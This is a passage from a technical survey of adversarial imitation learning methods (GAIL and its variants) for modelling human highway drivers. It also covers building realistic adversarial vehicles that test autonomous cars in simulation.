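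where $\delta$ is the largest difference between the shares that the policy and the humans give to any set of pairs. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.01. The car then spends at most one percentage point more of its discounted time over the marking than human drivers do. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective length of the drive in steps, so the total error grows in proportion to length and not with its square. The inequality says nothing about how small $\delta$ will be after training, though, and this depends on the data, the networks and some luck.

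Ho and Ermon's experiments support the argument outside driving. They trained expert policies with reinforcement learning, then gave the imitation methods a limited number of demonstrations, each about 50 state-action pairs long. On the hardest task, making a simulated humanoid walk, behavioural cloning never exceeded 60 per cent of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried. Cloning did better on one task, Reacher, where it needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

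GAIL needed a lot of simulation, about as much as the researchers had used to train the experts from the true reward. They suggested starting from a policy trained by behavioural cloning to save time.

### What happens to a rare cut-in

Suppose hard cut-ins make up 1 per cent of the pairs in the recordings. The table gives the best discriminator's output and the resulting reward for three policies, one that makes hard cut-ins more often than the human drivers, one that makes them equally often and one that makes them less often.

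| Share of hard cut-ins in the policy's pairs | $D$ for a hard cut-in | Reward for a hard cut-in | Reward for any other pair |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.095 | 0.74 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 2.4 | 0.69 |

The last column treats all other driving as a single category. This column matters because a reinforcement learning update depends on whether an action did better than the alternatives. A policy that cuts in too often receives a reward of 0.095 for a hard cut-in and 0.74 for driving normally, so it learns to cut in less. If the policy hardly ever cuts in, the reward for a hard cut-in is 2.4, and it learns to cut in more. The two rewards are equal only when the policy cuts in as often as drivers do in the recordings.

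GAIL thus pushes the frequency of a rare manoeuvre towards its frequency in the data. If the data are ordinary traffic, GAIL produces an ordinary driver that occasionally cuts in hard on whichever vehicle is nearby, because nothing in the reward singles out the vehicle under test. The reward discourages collisions even more, because recordings contain almost none. When the human share is zero, the optimal $D$ is 1 and the reward is 0, its lowest possible value.

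A larger share of cut-ins in the recordings raises this balance point, and an extra reward for cut-ins keeps the policy's cut-in rate above it.

### The first highway drivers

In *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017) trained GAIL policies on the NGSIM recordings of two Californian highways, using 45 minutes from each. The policy receives 51 numbers ten times a second. Eight describe the car and its lane, such as speed and distance to the markings. Forty come from 20 simulated beams around the car, which measure the distance and relative speed of the first vehicle they hit. The last three indicate whether the car has collided, has left the road, or is driving in reverse. The policy returns a probability distribution over acceleration and turn rate.

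Kuefler and colleagues compared policies with and without a recurrent layer, which stores information from earlier steps. A driver needs this memory when a truck hides a car that was visible a second ago. They trained both types with GAIL and with behavioural cloning, and added simpler statistical models and a rule-based driver that used IDM and MOBIL. Each model then drove 1,000 ten-second scenes 20 times.

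Cloning predicted the recorded path best for about two seconds, after which its errors grew. GAIL was more stable over the full ten seconds and had the lowest collision rate among the learned models. Its lane-change rate was the closest to the human rate, and the recurrent version did better than the one without memory.

Two of the recurrent policy's faults matter for adversarial use. It rarely braked harder than 3 m/s², though the recorded drivers sometimes did. If researchers use such a policy as the human driving prior, hard braking will look less natural than it is. The policy also kept alternating between small left and right turns on straight roads. One probable reason is that the discriminator scores one state-action pair at a time, and each small correction looks normal by itself.

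The collision rates also need careful interpretation because the other cars replayed their recorded paths and could react only by emergency braking when about to hit the learned car from behind. The rule-based driver, which should not collide, crashed about as often as the recurrent GAIL policy. Kuefler and colleagues suspect that the replayed cars' limited reactions were the cause.

### Many learned drivers on one road

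A policy trained among replayed cars may fail when it controls every car on the road. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, attribute this to a change in what the policy observes. During training, the cars around it drove exactly as people had. When copies of the policy drive those cars instead, each copy makes small errors that put its neighbours in situations they never encountered in training, and the errors spread from car to car.

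Parameter-sharing GAIL, or **PS-GAIL**, uses one network to drive many cars at once during training and combines every car's experience in the same update. The cars can still behave differently because each observes a different situation. The method assumes that all drivers have the same abilities and the same reward. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* acknowledges that this isn't true of real drivers but treats it as a workable approximation.

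Training begins with only a few cars controlled by the learned policy, because a hundred untrained cars would crash into one another before the policy learned anything. The researchers added 10 cars every 200 rounds for the first 1,000 rounds. They then trained for another 200 rounds with 100 cars, four times as much driving per round, and a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.95.

They also replaced the discriminator with a critic, which gives each pair a score instead of a probability. The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other. The exact rewards in the cut-in table no longer apply, but the critic's purpose is still to bring the policy's behaviour closer to the recordings.

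*Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* (2019) describes 20-second simulations in which learned policies control 100 of the recorded vehicles. The policies were trained on the first 15 minutes of recordings from one highway and tested on scenes from the next 30 minutes. As the number of policy-controlled cars rose, position error grew rapidly for the single-car policy and much more slowly for PS-GAIL.

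In an adversarial test, PS-GAIL is mainly useful for the background traffic. When the adversarial vehicle cuts in on the vehicle under test, the cars behind also have to react, which replayed cars cannot do properly.

### Penalties for dangerous driving

PS-GAIL drivers still collided and left the road too often. Reward augmented imitation learning, or **RAIL**, adds penalties to the reward that the critic provides. In the simple version, with a penalty size $R$, they are:

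| Event | Penalty |
|---|---:|
| Collision with another vehicle | $R$ |
| At least 0.1 m beyond the edge of the road | $R$ |
| Braking at 3 m/s² or more | $R/2$ |

If several events happen at once, only the largest penalty counts. In a smoother version, penalties start earlier, at half a metre from the edge for leaving the road and at 2 m/s² for braking.

RAIL produced fewer collisions, less hard braking and less driving off the road than PS-GAIL. It also followed the recorded paths more closely, so the penalties improved the imitation in this experiment. The penalties gave the policy direct information about events that are almost absent from the recordings.

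An adversarial vehicle needs some of the behaviour that these penalties suppress. If it merges in front of the vehicle under test and then brakes at 4 m/s², RAIL deducts $R/2$ at every step of the braking, and $R$ if the cars collide, regardless of fault. Only the penalty for leaving the road is clearly worth keeping. A RAIL policy therefore suits background traffic but is a questionable human driving prior for an adversary, because some of its caution comes from the researchers' penalties rather than the recorded drivers.

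However, RAIL supplies the technique for building an adversary. A designer who can add a collision penalty to the imitation reward can also reverse its sign for collisions with the vehicle under test, rewarding the adversary for causing them. Kuefler and colleagues had already suggested combining GAIL's reward with a hand-written one to produce particular driving styles.

### Rewards that depend on how long a drive lasts

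Since $D$ lies between 0 and 1, the reward $-\log D$ is always positive, and a longer drive collects more of it even if the driving is no more human-like. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) identified this as a general bias in adversarial imitation. When an episode ends early, such as after a crash, the algorithm implicitly assigns zero reward to all the time that would have followed, so an always-positive reward acts as a bonus for survival. The alternative, $\log(1-D)$, is always negative and cannot teach a policy to survive.

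A survival bonus is mostly harmless in ordinary driving, because people also try not to crash, but it can outweigh an adversarial vehicle's reward for causing a collision. If the policy imitates perfectly, every step earns 0.69, and 100 remaining steps are worth about 44 at a discount factor of 0.99. If a collision ends the episode and earns a one-off reward of 1, the policy should avoid it, however natural the collision would look. Researchers who combine imitation and collision rewards without checking for this effect may conclude that humanlike drivers can't be dangerous, when the policy avoided collisions because they end the episode early.

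The opposite problem appeared in a driving experiment by Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving*. They used **adversarial inverse reinforcement learning** (AIRL), a relative of GAIL that also tries to recover a reward function that explains the recorded driving. In the sign convention used here, its discriminator has the form

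$$D(s,a)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)},$$

and its reward is

$$r(s,a)=\log\frac{1-D(s,a)}{D(s,a)}+k=f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)+k.$$

The learned function $f$ measures how attractive each action is to human drivers. The term $-\log\pi$ favours varied behaviour, and $k$ is a constant. With $k=0$ and the best discriminator, the hard cut-in from the earlier example would earn a reward of −2.3 when the policy overuses it, 0 when the frequencies match, and 2.3 when the policy underuses it.

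A discriminator can usually recognise generated driving, so with $k=0$ the average reward was negative. The cars learned to leave the road immediately because that ended the episode and stopped the negative rewards. Konstantinidis and colleagues fixed this by setting $k=5$, which keeps the reward positive unless $D$ exceeds 0.993. The constant doesn't change the ranking of two drives of equal length, but it makes a long drive worth more than a short one.

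### Human likeness and crash rates

Once corrected, AIRL drove much more safely than behavioural cloning. Konstantinidis and colleagues trained AIRL on the INTERACTION dataset, using one policy shared by all vehicles and updated with PPO. Training took 43 hours on one graphics card. In testing, the policy controlled every vehicle in a scene for ten seconds. They repeated the whole experiment with seven random starting points.

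| After ten seconds | Behavioural cloning | AIRL |
|---|---:|---:|
| Position error | 14.35 m | 13.63 m |
| Vehicles that collided | 10.61% | 0.65% |
| Vehicles that left the road | 5.88% | 0.23% |

The position errors differ by only 5 per cent, while the collision rates differ by a factor of 16. A small average distance from the recorded path is therefore weak evidence that a policy can drive. This measure can also penalise a simulated driver for making a human choice that the recorded driver did not make.

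Even 0.65 per cent amounts to roughly one collision for every 26 minutes that a vehicle drives, far above the rate for human drivers in Michigan. The comparison is rough because INTERACTION consists of busy junctions, roundabouts and merges, but the difference is far too large for the choice of sites to explain. If researchers build an adversarial vehicle on such a policy, some of its collisions will be imitation errors. They can estimate how many by running the same scenes without the adversarial reward.

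Before training, the researchers also excluded scenes in which a vehicle could not be assigned a route, for example because it made an illegal turn. This made sense for their aim of predicting normal traffic, but a tester might want an adversary to copy illegal turns.

### Unstable training

GAIL trains two networks against each other, and either can get too far ahead of the other. Suppose the discriminator becomes so good that it gives 0.99 to a fairly humanlike action and 0.999 to a poor one. The rewards are then 0.010 and 0.001. Both are almost zero, and noise in the estimates can easily hide the difference between them when the policy is updated.

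Exploration makes this more likely. During training the policy has to try varied actions, so its steering is noisier than a person's, and the discriminator can tell the two apart by the noise alone, regardless of how well the policy drives. Konstantinidis and colleagues therefore added equally strong noise to the recorded actions whenever they trained the discriminator. The PS-GAIL researchers instead trained their critic on generated pairs from the three most recent rounds and rescaled the rewards to a fixed average and spread.

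The need for such measures is evidence that the basic algorithm is fragile. Yun, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Parallelized and Randomized Adversarial Imitation Learning for Safety-Critical Self-Driving Vehicles*, describe GAIL as sensitive to implementation details and prone to settling on a mediocre policy. They replaced gradient-based policy updates with a random search over the parameters of a simpler policy. They also call their method RAIL, but here the R stands for "randomized". Their policy chooses among only five actions, such as accelerating or changing lane to the left, so it isn't directly comparable with policies that control steering continuously.

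A single successful training run is therefore weak evidence for any method in this family. The seven runs by Konstantinidis and colleagues are more informative. AIRL's collision rate averaged 0.65%, with a standard deviation of 0.26 percentage points. That spread is large relative to the mean but small compared with the gap between AIRL and behavioural cloning.

### Loss of variety

In theory, an optimal GAIL policy reproduces the whole range of human driving. In practice, a trained policy may reproduce only part of that range, a failure known as **mode collapse**. Every simulated driver might then behave in much the same way.

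*Modeling Human Driving Behavior* tests whether a GAIL policy can take over from a driver and continue in the same style. The demonstrations came from simulated cars on an oval track, so the correct style was known. IDM and MOBIL drove the cars with four different settings: aggressive, passive, speeding with large gaps, and slow with small gaps. The policy kept the driver's style for about ten seconds and then drifted towards that of an average driver. The paper attributes this to accumulating errors and to GAIL's tendency to concentrate on some types of behaviour at the expense of others.

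Most cut-ins last less than ten seconds, so the drift may not affect a single encounter that begins in the right style. It is a bigger problem for a test series, which needs many different adversaries. One response is InfoGAIL, a variant of GAIL that gives the policy an explicit style variable.

### New roads and other traffic densities

After training, a GAIL policy no longer has a discriminator to correct it, so it can fail in traffic unlike that in its recordings. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Customized Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Driving Behavior Modeling in Traffic Simulation*, trained several methods on drone video of one road and tested them on another. They had 2.4 hours of video altogether. Their own method, **Cus-GAIL**, makes four changes to GAIL:

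- It sorts drivers into conservative, normal and aggressive, and the discriminator learns to recognise these classes as well as generated driving.
- It uses separate branches of the policy for different traffic signs and types of road.
- It adds synthetic examples of rare manoeuvres, made by altering the speed, acceleration or turning angle at some point in a recorded example and simulating what follows, or by changing the surrounding vehicles.
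- It compares the policy's action with that of a cloned policy. If they differ greatly, it assumes that the situation is unfamiliar and takes the action from the most similar stored situation.

The first two result columns below give the error in acceleration on each road. The third gives the share of driving time the simulated vehicles spent in collision, and the last compares their average speed with that of the real traffic.

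| Method | Error, training road | Error, new road | Time in collision | Speed above real traffic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.456 | 0.788 | 65.2% | 83% |
| GAIL | 0.187 | 0.309 | 22.7% | 44% |
| PS-GAIL | 0.092 | 0.115 | 25.1% | 37% |
| Cus-GAIL | 0.052 | 0.091 | 8.8% | 12% |

On the new road, error rose by 65 per cent for GAIL, 75 per cent for Cus-GAIL and 25 per cent for PS-GAIL. Cus-GAIL had the smallest error on both roads, so it imitates better overall, but it does not seem to transfer better in relative terms. With only two roads, even this ranking is uncertain.

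The experiment doesn't isolate traffic density, because a new road changes the layout and the traffic together. There is still good reason to expect the discriminator to misjudge driving when density changes. Few people move into a 10-metre gap in light traffic, so a discriminator trained on recordings of light traffic would classify the manoeuvre as abnormal. The naturalness reward would then penalise an adversarial vehicle for making the same move in a traffic jam, where it is routine. Conversely, a discriminator trained on recordings of a jam could reward a cut-in that would be reckless on a fast, open road, unless it has learned to take speed into account.

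Zhu and colleagues also added their changes to GAIL one at a time. Driver classes reduced the time in collision from 22.7 to 12.1 per cent, and the separate branches reduced it further to 8.6 per cent. The branches had the largest effect on the acceleration error on the new road, cutting it from 0.273 to 0.098. Synthetic data reduced this error only slightly, to 0.091, and left the time in collision almost unchanged at 8.8 per cent. The comparison has no separate entry for the fourth change, the check against a cloned policy, so its contribution is unclear.

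The synthetic data are nevertheless the most interesting part for adversarial driving. The researchers added 1,500 synthetic examples of cutting in to the 410 recorded ones, and 1,420 synthetic examples of running red lights to the 22 recorded ones. By the reasoning behind the cut-in table, these additions raise the frequency that the policy learns to match. But most of the examples come from a program, so a policy that reproduces them closely may still cut in differently from a person.

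Two other features of Cus-GAIL make it less useful for training an adversary. Its check for unfamiliar situations can replace an unusual action with a more familiar one just as a collision is near. It also gives more reward to driving close to the centre of a style, so its aggressive driver should resemble a typical aggressive driver more than the most dangerous ones in the recordings.

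## Learning aggressive driving from selected recordings and driving styles

GAIL pushes the frequency of a manoeuvre towards its frequency in the demonstrations, so researchers can make a policy more aggressive by changing what it imitates, without needing a reward for endangering anyone. They can train it only on recordings of dangerous moments, or give it an extra input that selects a driving style.

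### Choosing the dangerous moments

A filter needs a measure of danger that a program can compute from positions and speeds. A common one is **time to collision**, the gap between two cars divided by their closing speed. In the highway cut-in, a gap of 12 metres at a closing speed of 6 metres per second gives a time to collision of 2 seconds.

A threshold on time to collision alone mixes easy encounters with hard ones. The braking needed to avoid contact is $v^2/(2g)$, where $v$ is the closing speed and $g$ is the gap, which equals the closing speed divided by twice the time to collision. At a time to collision of 2 seconds, the car behind must brake at 1.5 m/s² if the closing speed is 6 m/s, but at 5 m/s² if the closing speed is 20 m/s. A low time to collision can also be the fault of the car behind, which may have been speeding towards a driver who changed lane normally. A policy that imitates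 the lane changer then learns nothing aggressive.

Filtering recordings by how hard the car behind brakes has a similar problem. An inattentive driver can brake late and hard after a mild cut-in, and an aggressive cut-in can look harmless because the driver behind was alert and slowed early.

Hard braking is also difficult to measure. Programs usually calculate acceleration from successive positions, which magnifies small errors. The NGSIM recordings have ten frames a second, so an error of 2 centimetres in one position produces a false acceleration of 4 m/s². A filter that selects extreme values will therefore collect many such errors. Smoothing removes some of them, and *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* smooths the NGSIM trajectories before training. However, too much smoothing also flattens real emergency braking.

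A third criterion is the duration of a lane change. *Emergency Lane-Change Simulation* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept only lane changes that took less than 2 seconds. To move 3.7 metres sideways, about the width of a lane, in 2 seconds, a car that travels straight before and after must reach a sideways acceleration of at least 3.7 m/s², which is a violent swerve at highway speed. But the measured duration depends on how the start and end of the lane change are defined, and a fast lane change on an empty road endangers nobody.

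### What filtering costs

The first drawback of this approach is that suitable recordings are scarce. Xiong and colleagues found 520 suitable lane changes in the highD dataset, which covers more than 110,500 vehicles. Each lasts less than 2 seconds, so together they amount to less than 18 minutes of driving. *Generative Modeling of Adversarial Lane-Change Scenario* (2025) also has to search NGSIM and INTERACTION for hazardous behaviour, because open datasets do not systematically include rare scenarios.

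A small set of demonstrations is a particular problem for GAIL. A large discriminator network may memorise the few recorded examples and classify everything else as generated, however humanlike, so the rewards fall to almost zero.

Short clips also leave out the driving before and after the manoeuvre. A policy trained on them may learn to cross the lane marking but not to draw level with another car and wait for a gap. Mixing the clips with ordinary driving helps, and the proportions determine how aggressive the policy becomes. If hard cut-ins make up 1 per cent of ordinary driving and 100 per cent of the selected clips, they make up about 50 per cent of an equal mixture, and GAIL trains the policy to match that share.

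The second drawback is harder to avoid. Nearly all the selected encounters are near misses, which ended safely because somebody braked, swerved or gave up the manoeuvre. The recordings therefore include the actions that prevented crashes, and may include no crashes. Suppose the tightest recorded cut-in leaves a gap of 3 metres. If the policy leaves only 1 metre, the discriminator classifies the cut-in as generated because nothing like it occurs in the demonstrations. The reward is then close to zero, and the next update moves the policy back towards 3 metres.

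A car controlled by a policy trained on near misses can still collide with the vehicle under test. In the recording, the driver behind may have eased off as soon as the car cutting in began to drift sideways. If the vehicle under test reacts only once that car has crossed the lane marking, the same cut-in may end in a collision. Such a collision is informative because a human driver avoided one in a very similar encounter.

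But it may disappear if GAIL training continues against the vehicle under test. The policy would then learn to leave more room for a slow-reacting vehicle, since this keeps the encounter similar to the recordings. Researchers who want to expose slow reactions should therefore train the policy in other traffic and keep it fixed during the test.

### InfoGAIL and the hidden code

A policy can also learn from all the recorded drivers and separate their styles, instead of discarding the calm ones. Aggressive and passive drivers behave differently even on the same road in the same traffic, but ordinary GAIL's objective does not reward separating them. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) adds an input $c$, called a **latent code**, to the policy, which becomes $\pi(a\mid s,c)$. The program draws a code at random before each simulated drive and keeps it fixed throughout.

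InfoGAIL trains another network, $Q$, to predict the code from the driving, and gives the policy extra reward when the prediction is right. Without this reward, the policy could drive the same way whatever the code's value. The reward encourages different behaviour for different codes, while the discriminator keeps all of it close to the demonstrations.

In formal terms, the method raises the **mutual information** between the code and the drive $\tau$, which measures how much the drive reveals about the code. The exact quantity is hard to calculate, so InfoGAIL uses a lower bound:

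$$L_I(\pi,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\big[\log Q(c\mid\tau)\big]+H(c)\;\le\;I(c;\tau).$$

The term $H(c)$ is the entropy of the code, or the uncertainty about it before anyone sees the drive. With two equally likely codes, $H(c)=\log 2\approx0.69$. If both codes produce the same driving, $Q$'s best prediction is a probability of 0.5 for each, and the bound is zero. If $Q$ gives the correct code a probability of 0.9, the bound is about 0.59.

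Writing $V(\pi,D)$ for the usual GAIL objective, the new objective is

$$\min_{\pi,Q}\max_D\;V(\pi,D)-\lambda_1L_I(\pi,Q),$$

where $\lambda_1$ sets the importance of making the code recognisable. To save computation, $Q$ guesses from one state-action pair at a time.

Li and colleagues tested InfoGAIL in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, with a policy that received camera images. They recorded 80 short drives in which a person passed another car on the left or right, and 80 in which the person took a bend in the inside or outside lane. They gave the algorithm two codes and no labels, and in each task the codes came to correspond to the two manoeuvres. For passing, $Q$ assigned 81.9 per cent of the human state-action pairs to the correct side, compared with 50 per cent for chance and 90.8 per cent for a neural network trained with labels.

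In the passing task, ordinary GAIL overtook on the right and then swung suddenly to the left, so part of the drive resembled an overtake on the left. Li and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator, which scores single state-action pairs. An adversarial vehicle trained on mixed styles could likewise combine pieces of cautious and aggressive driving into a manoeuvre that no person would make.

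InfoGAIL reduces this problem, but its mutual-information term does not tie the code to aggression. In these experiments, the codes separated left from right, or inside from outside, because those were the differences in the data. On a highway, they might separate slow lanes from fast ones rather than levels of aggression. Researchers therefore have to run the policy with each code to find out what behaviour it produces.

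Rare styles are also hard to isolate. InfoGAIL assumes that the frequency of each code is known before training, and the driving experiments made the codes equally likely. Suppose 5 per cent of recorded drivers are aggressive and the policy has two equally likely codes. Each code has to account for half of the driving, so the aggressive drivers will at best share a code with many ordinary drivers, and that code will produce only occasional aggression. More codes or unequal frequencies could help, but someone has to choose them without knowing how many drivers are aggressive.

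### Inferring a style from recent driving

InfoGAIL chooses its style code at random, which causes a problem when a simulation starts from a real traffic recording. A driver may have kept a distance from the car ahead for several seconds before the learned policy takes over with an aggressive code. To avoid this mismatch, *Burn-In Demonstrations for Multi-Modal Imitation Learning* (Kuefler and Kochenderfer, 2017) introduces **Burn-InfoGAIL**, which chooses the code from the driver's behaviour in the five seconds before the handover, called the "burn-in". The network $Q$ predicts a style for each state-action pair in the burn-in, and the most frequent prediction becomes the code for the rest of the drive.

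This creates a loophole. Since $Q$ now both chooses the code and tries to recognise it later, it can assign the same code to every driver and always be right. To prevent this, Kuefler and Kochenderfer add a reward for the entropy of the average prediction,

$$\lambda\,H\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[Q(c\mid\tau)\big]\Big),$$

where the average runs over many burn-ins. With four codes, the entropy is zero if every driver gets the same one and reaches its maximum, $\log 4\approx1.39$, if the codes are equally common. Without this term, $Q$ did collapse to a single code, and its predictions were perfectly accurate and useless.

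The demonstrators were the rule-based cars on an oval track whose styles an ordinary GAIL policy could keep up for only about ten seconds. They fell into four classes:

| Class | Speed | Acceleration | Distance to the car ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | High | High | Small |
| Passive | Low | Low | Large |
| Speeder | High | High | Large |
| Tailgating | Low | Low | Small |

Each car's desired speed also varied at random, so cars in the same class did not all drive identically. Kuefler and Kochenderfer used 960 five-second demonstrations for training and another 480 to test whether $Q$ could recover the classes.

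Adjusted mutual information measures how well the inferred groups match the true driving classes, with 0 for a grouping no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. Burn-InfoGAIL scored 0.38 and InfoGAIL 0.16. A conventional classifier scored 0.95, but it had the correct labels during training. Five seconds of driving therefore contain nearly enough information to identify the class, and most of the difficulty is in discovering the classes without labels.

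In a second test, the policies drove for 30 seconds from 1,000 starting points. Burn-InfoGAIL stayed closest to the demonstrators' speed and position for the longest time. The table gives the share of time each policy spent in three undesirable driving situations.

| Method | Off the road | In collision | Driving in reverse |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Burn-InfoGAIL | 7.4% | 6.1% | 0% |
| InfoGAIL | 3.3% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
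| GAIL | 16.5% | 5.9% | 17.7% |
| Cloned policy with a style code | 75.6% | 2.1% | 0% |

These figures count every moment of contact, because the simulation continued after a collision, so they are not crash rates. The cloned policy's low collision figure is probably misleading too, since the policy spent three-quarters of its time off the road. Even so, 6.1 per cent of a 30-second drive is almost 2 seconds, so poor driving would account for some of an aggressive policy's crashes.

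One of the four codes produced aggressive driving. When Kuefler and Kochenderfer ran the policy ten times with each code from the same scene, it changed lanes more often and travelled farther with this code than with the others. Another code produced clearly passive driving, and the remaining two fell in between. This is encouraging, but the driving classes were equally common and came from a program with fixed settings. Real drivers vary continuously, and the same person may drive more aggressively when late for work. The comparison also gives little indication of how dangerous the aggressive driving was to surrounding cars.

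### Conditional GAIL and labelled traffic

Because the labelled classifier did so much better, it makes sense to label the data before training. In *A dynamic test scenario generation method for autonomous vehicles*, Jia and colleagues (2024) first cluster real traffic environments by similarity. They then use **conditional GAIL**, which takes the resulting class labels as input, so that the model can generate different types of traffic on request.

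The label changes what the policy has to match. In the usual form of conditional GAIL, the policy and the discriminator both receive the label $y$, and the best discriminator is

$$D^*(s,a\mid y)=\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a\mid y)}{\rho_\pi(s,a\mid y)+\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a\mid y)}.$$

Conditional GAIL compares each generated state-action pair only with human pairs from the same class. Suppose hard cut-ins make up 1 per cent of all recorded driving but 20 per cent of one class, such as dense traffic near an exit. Ordinary GAIL trains the policy to produce hard cut-ins at the overall rate of 1 per cent, whereas conditional GAIL trains it to produce them at 20 per cent when a tester requests that class. The tester can therefore generate demanding traffic without discarding the rest of the data.

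Jia and colleagues wanted surrounding vehicles to respond to the vehicle under test instead of following predefined paths. They tried the method on a typical lane-change scenario because it involves frequent interaction. They report that the method further tests how an autonomous vehicle handles changing situations and can be used to infer its weaknesses.

Engineers can use the labels to look for a vehicle's weaknesses by checking whether it has far more close calls in one class of traffic than in another. But a label describes the type of traffic, not a driver's temperament or aim. An aggressive driver may appear in several classes, and a dangerous class may consist of polite drivers with very little space.

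Jia and colleagues describe the drivers in this method as agents with human behaviour, so they react as people do and do not pursue the vehicle under test. *Quantitative Representation of Autonomous Driving Scenario Difficulty Based on Adversarial Policy Search* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless discusses the method alongside adversarial ones. The term "adversarial" describes the method's purpose of finding failures better than it describes the drivers.

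### Learning the swerve separately from the attack

Xiong and colleagues' method is closely related to these approaches but does not use GAIL. It learns the shape of an emergency lane change by imitation, then trains a car through reinforcement learning to use that shape against other cars.

The imitation stage uses a sequence generative adversarial network (SeqGAN), whose generator produces a lane change step by step. The discriminator compares complete sequences, which avoids the weakness that made GAIL swing left after passing on the right. The algorithm scores an unfinished sequence by completing it many times and averaging the discriminator's scores. Xiong and colleagues replaced the standard discriminator with a recurrent network and also changed the generator.

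The model learns only the sideways position and forward speed over time for each of the 520 lane changes, with every path shifted to start at zero. The data do not include the positions of other cars, so the generator can learn how people swerve, but not what made them swerve or how much room they thought they had. GAIL instead learns from pairs of situation and action, so it can in principle learn when people begin the manoeuvre.

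To measure realism, the researchers generated 50,000 sequences and calculated their average negative log-likelihood under a model of the real data. A lower value means the sequences are more probable under that model. The recurrent discriminator reduced the average from 11.24 to 10.37, and a further change to the generator reduced it to 10.11. With only 50 training examples, the improved method scored 11.45 and the original SeqGAN 13.14. However, these scores don't show that the generator learned a variety of swerves, because a generator that produced the single most probable lane change every time would get the best possible score.

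Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Generation of Hazardous Lane-changing Scenarios for Automated Vehicle Testing*, applied a similar network to emergency lane changes from NGSIM. They generated 50,000 dangerous scenarios, and in 99.54 per cent of them the time to collision was below 1 second. Such a short time can still be manageable. At exactly 1 second and a closing speed of 6 m/s, for example, the vehicle under test has to brake at 3 m/s² if it reacts at once.

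Xiong and colleagues go further by letting the adversarial vehicle respond. It starts its attack when the time to collision falls below 2.5 seconds, which they take as the human reaction threshold. A recurrent version of PPO, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, then chooses its actions. The reward includes terms for causing a collision, staying near a target path and resembling the generated lane change.

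The reward measures resemblance with cosine similarity, which compares the shape of two sequences but ignores their scale. If the car moved twice as far sideways as the generated example at every step, the similarity would still be the maximum of 1, although the manoeuvre would need twice the sideways acceleration. The other reward terms and the car's physical limits restrict this, but a high similarity score alone does not guarantee a humanlike swerve.

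**Model predictive control** keeps the motion physically possible. At each step, the controller plans five steps ahead to find the acceleration and steering that best follow the path chosen by PPO, with limits on both controls and on how quickly they can change. It carries out only the first step, then replans from the car's new position. In a CARLA example, this replaced erratic changes in acceleration and steering with smooth ones. The controller doesn't ensure humanlike driving, because a smooth path can still be one that no human would choose.

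Xiong and colleagues compared the complete method with several baselines, including grid search, which divides the possible manoeuvres into a limited set and tries every combination, and manual design, which uses the settings and programs of a CARLA driving competition. They report that their attack caused collisions at a significantly higher rate than the baselines, with relatively little computing time. Over 100 runs, the imitation stage brought the attacker's paths closer to the generated lane changes than reinforcement learning alone did.

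The higher collision rate is expected because the method trains for collisions. It does not show that the successful attacks were humanlike or that they would work on a modern driving system. Xiong and colleagues leave tests against state-of-the-art driving algorithms for future work.

### Aggression without a target

Imitation learning can reproduce the realistic timing, plausible reactions and occasional rudeness of drivers in real traffic. But recordings of ordinary traffic rarely show a driver who wants to make a particular vehicle fail. If the vehicle under test slows down to make room, a driver model trained on such recordings will probably take the space and drive on, whereas an attacker would slow down as well.

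More data, even if it included road rage, would not necessarily teach a policy to target the vehicle under test. The early highway policies took simulated beams as input, and these do not distinguish that vehicle from other cars. If a policy with such inputs becomes aggressive, it will be aggressive towards all cars.

Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning in CARLA, without human demonstrations, to train an adversarial vehicle that pursues the vehicle under test. The adversary first accelerates past the other vehicle, then cuts in and changes speed, and finally moves sideways to keep blocking it. They saved the policy at different stages of training and used these versions to build a model with a continuous difficulty setting. At 0.2 the adversary hardly disturbs the vehicle behind it, at 0.5 it cuts in and brakes sharply, and at the maximum it keeps obstructing until there is a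 collision. Unlike an InfoGAIL code, this setting was designed to represent difficulty. The method does not ensure that the adversary drives as people do, and Yang and colleagues plan to add large sets of natural driving data to make the scenarios more realistic.

Like RAIL, InfoGAIL can use an extra reward. Li and colleagues point out that the demonstrators' abilities limit what an imitator can achieve. In a racing experiment without style codes, a person provided 20 demonstrations of driving as fast as possible without crashing. The imitator covered an average distance of 1,124 without an extra reward and 1,227 with a reward for speed, compared with 1,204 for the person. The rewarded imitator beat the person by only 2 per cent, but the same technique could reward an adversarial vehicle for leaving less room than the tightest recorded cut-in.

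## Adding a reward for endangering the vehicle under test

*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the usual pattern as an objective that steers the adversarial vehicle into a collision, plus some regularisation to keep the scenario reasonable. GAIL can supply the regularisation as a human driving prior, but other methods can also reward the adversary for both danger and human likeness.

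Hao, Cui and colleagues (2024) built an adversary this way in *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*. They report a 44 per cent "efficiency gain" over their baseline, although their adversary causes fewer collisions than one trained without the human driving prior.

### From a human driving prior to an adversary

Hao and colleagues used recordings from NGSIM and INTERACTION. They first calibrated the rule-based models IDM and MOBIL on the recordings to get a coarse description of how people follow other cars and change lanes. They then used GAIL to learn the human driving prior, a policy with continuous actions.

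PPO then trains the adversarial vehicle. At each step, the vehicle's reward is

$$r_t=c_t+h_t+0.02\,n_t,\qquad n_t=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{25-\mathrm{KL}_t}{25},\,0,\,1\Big).$$

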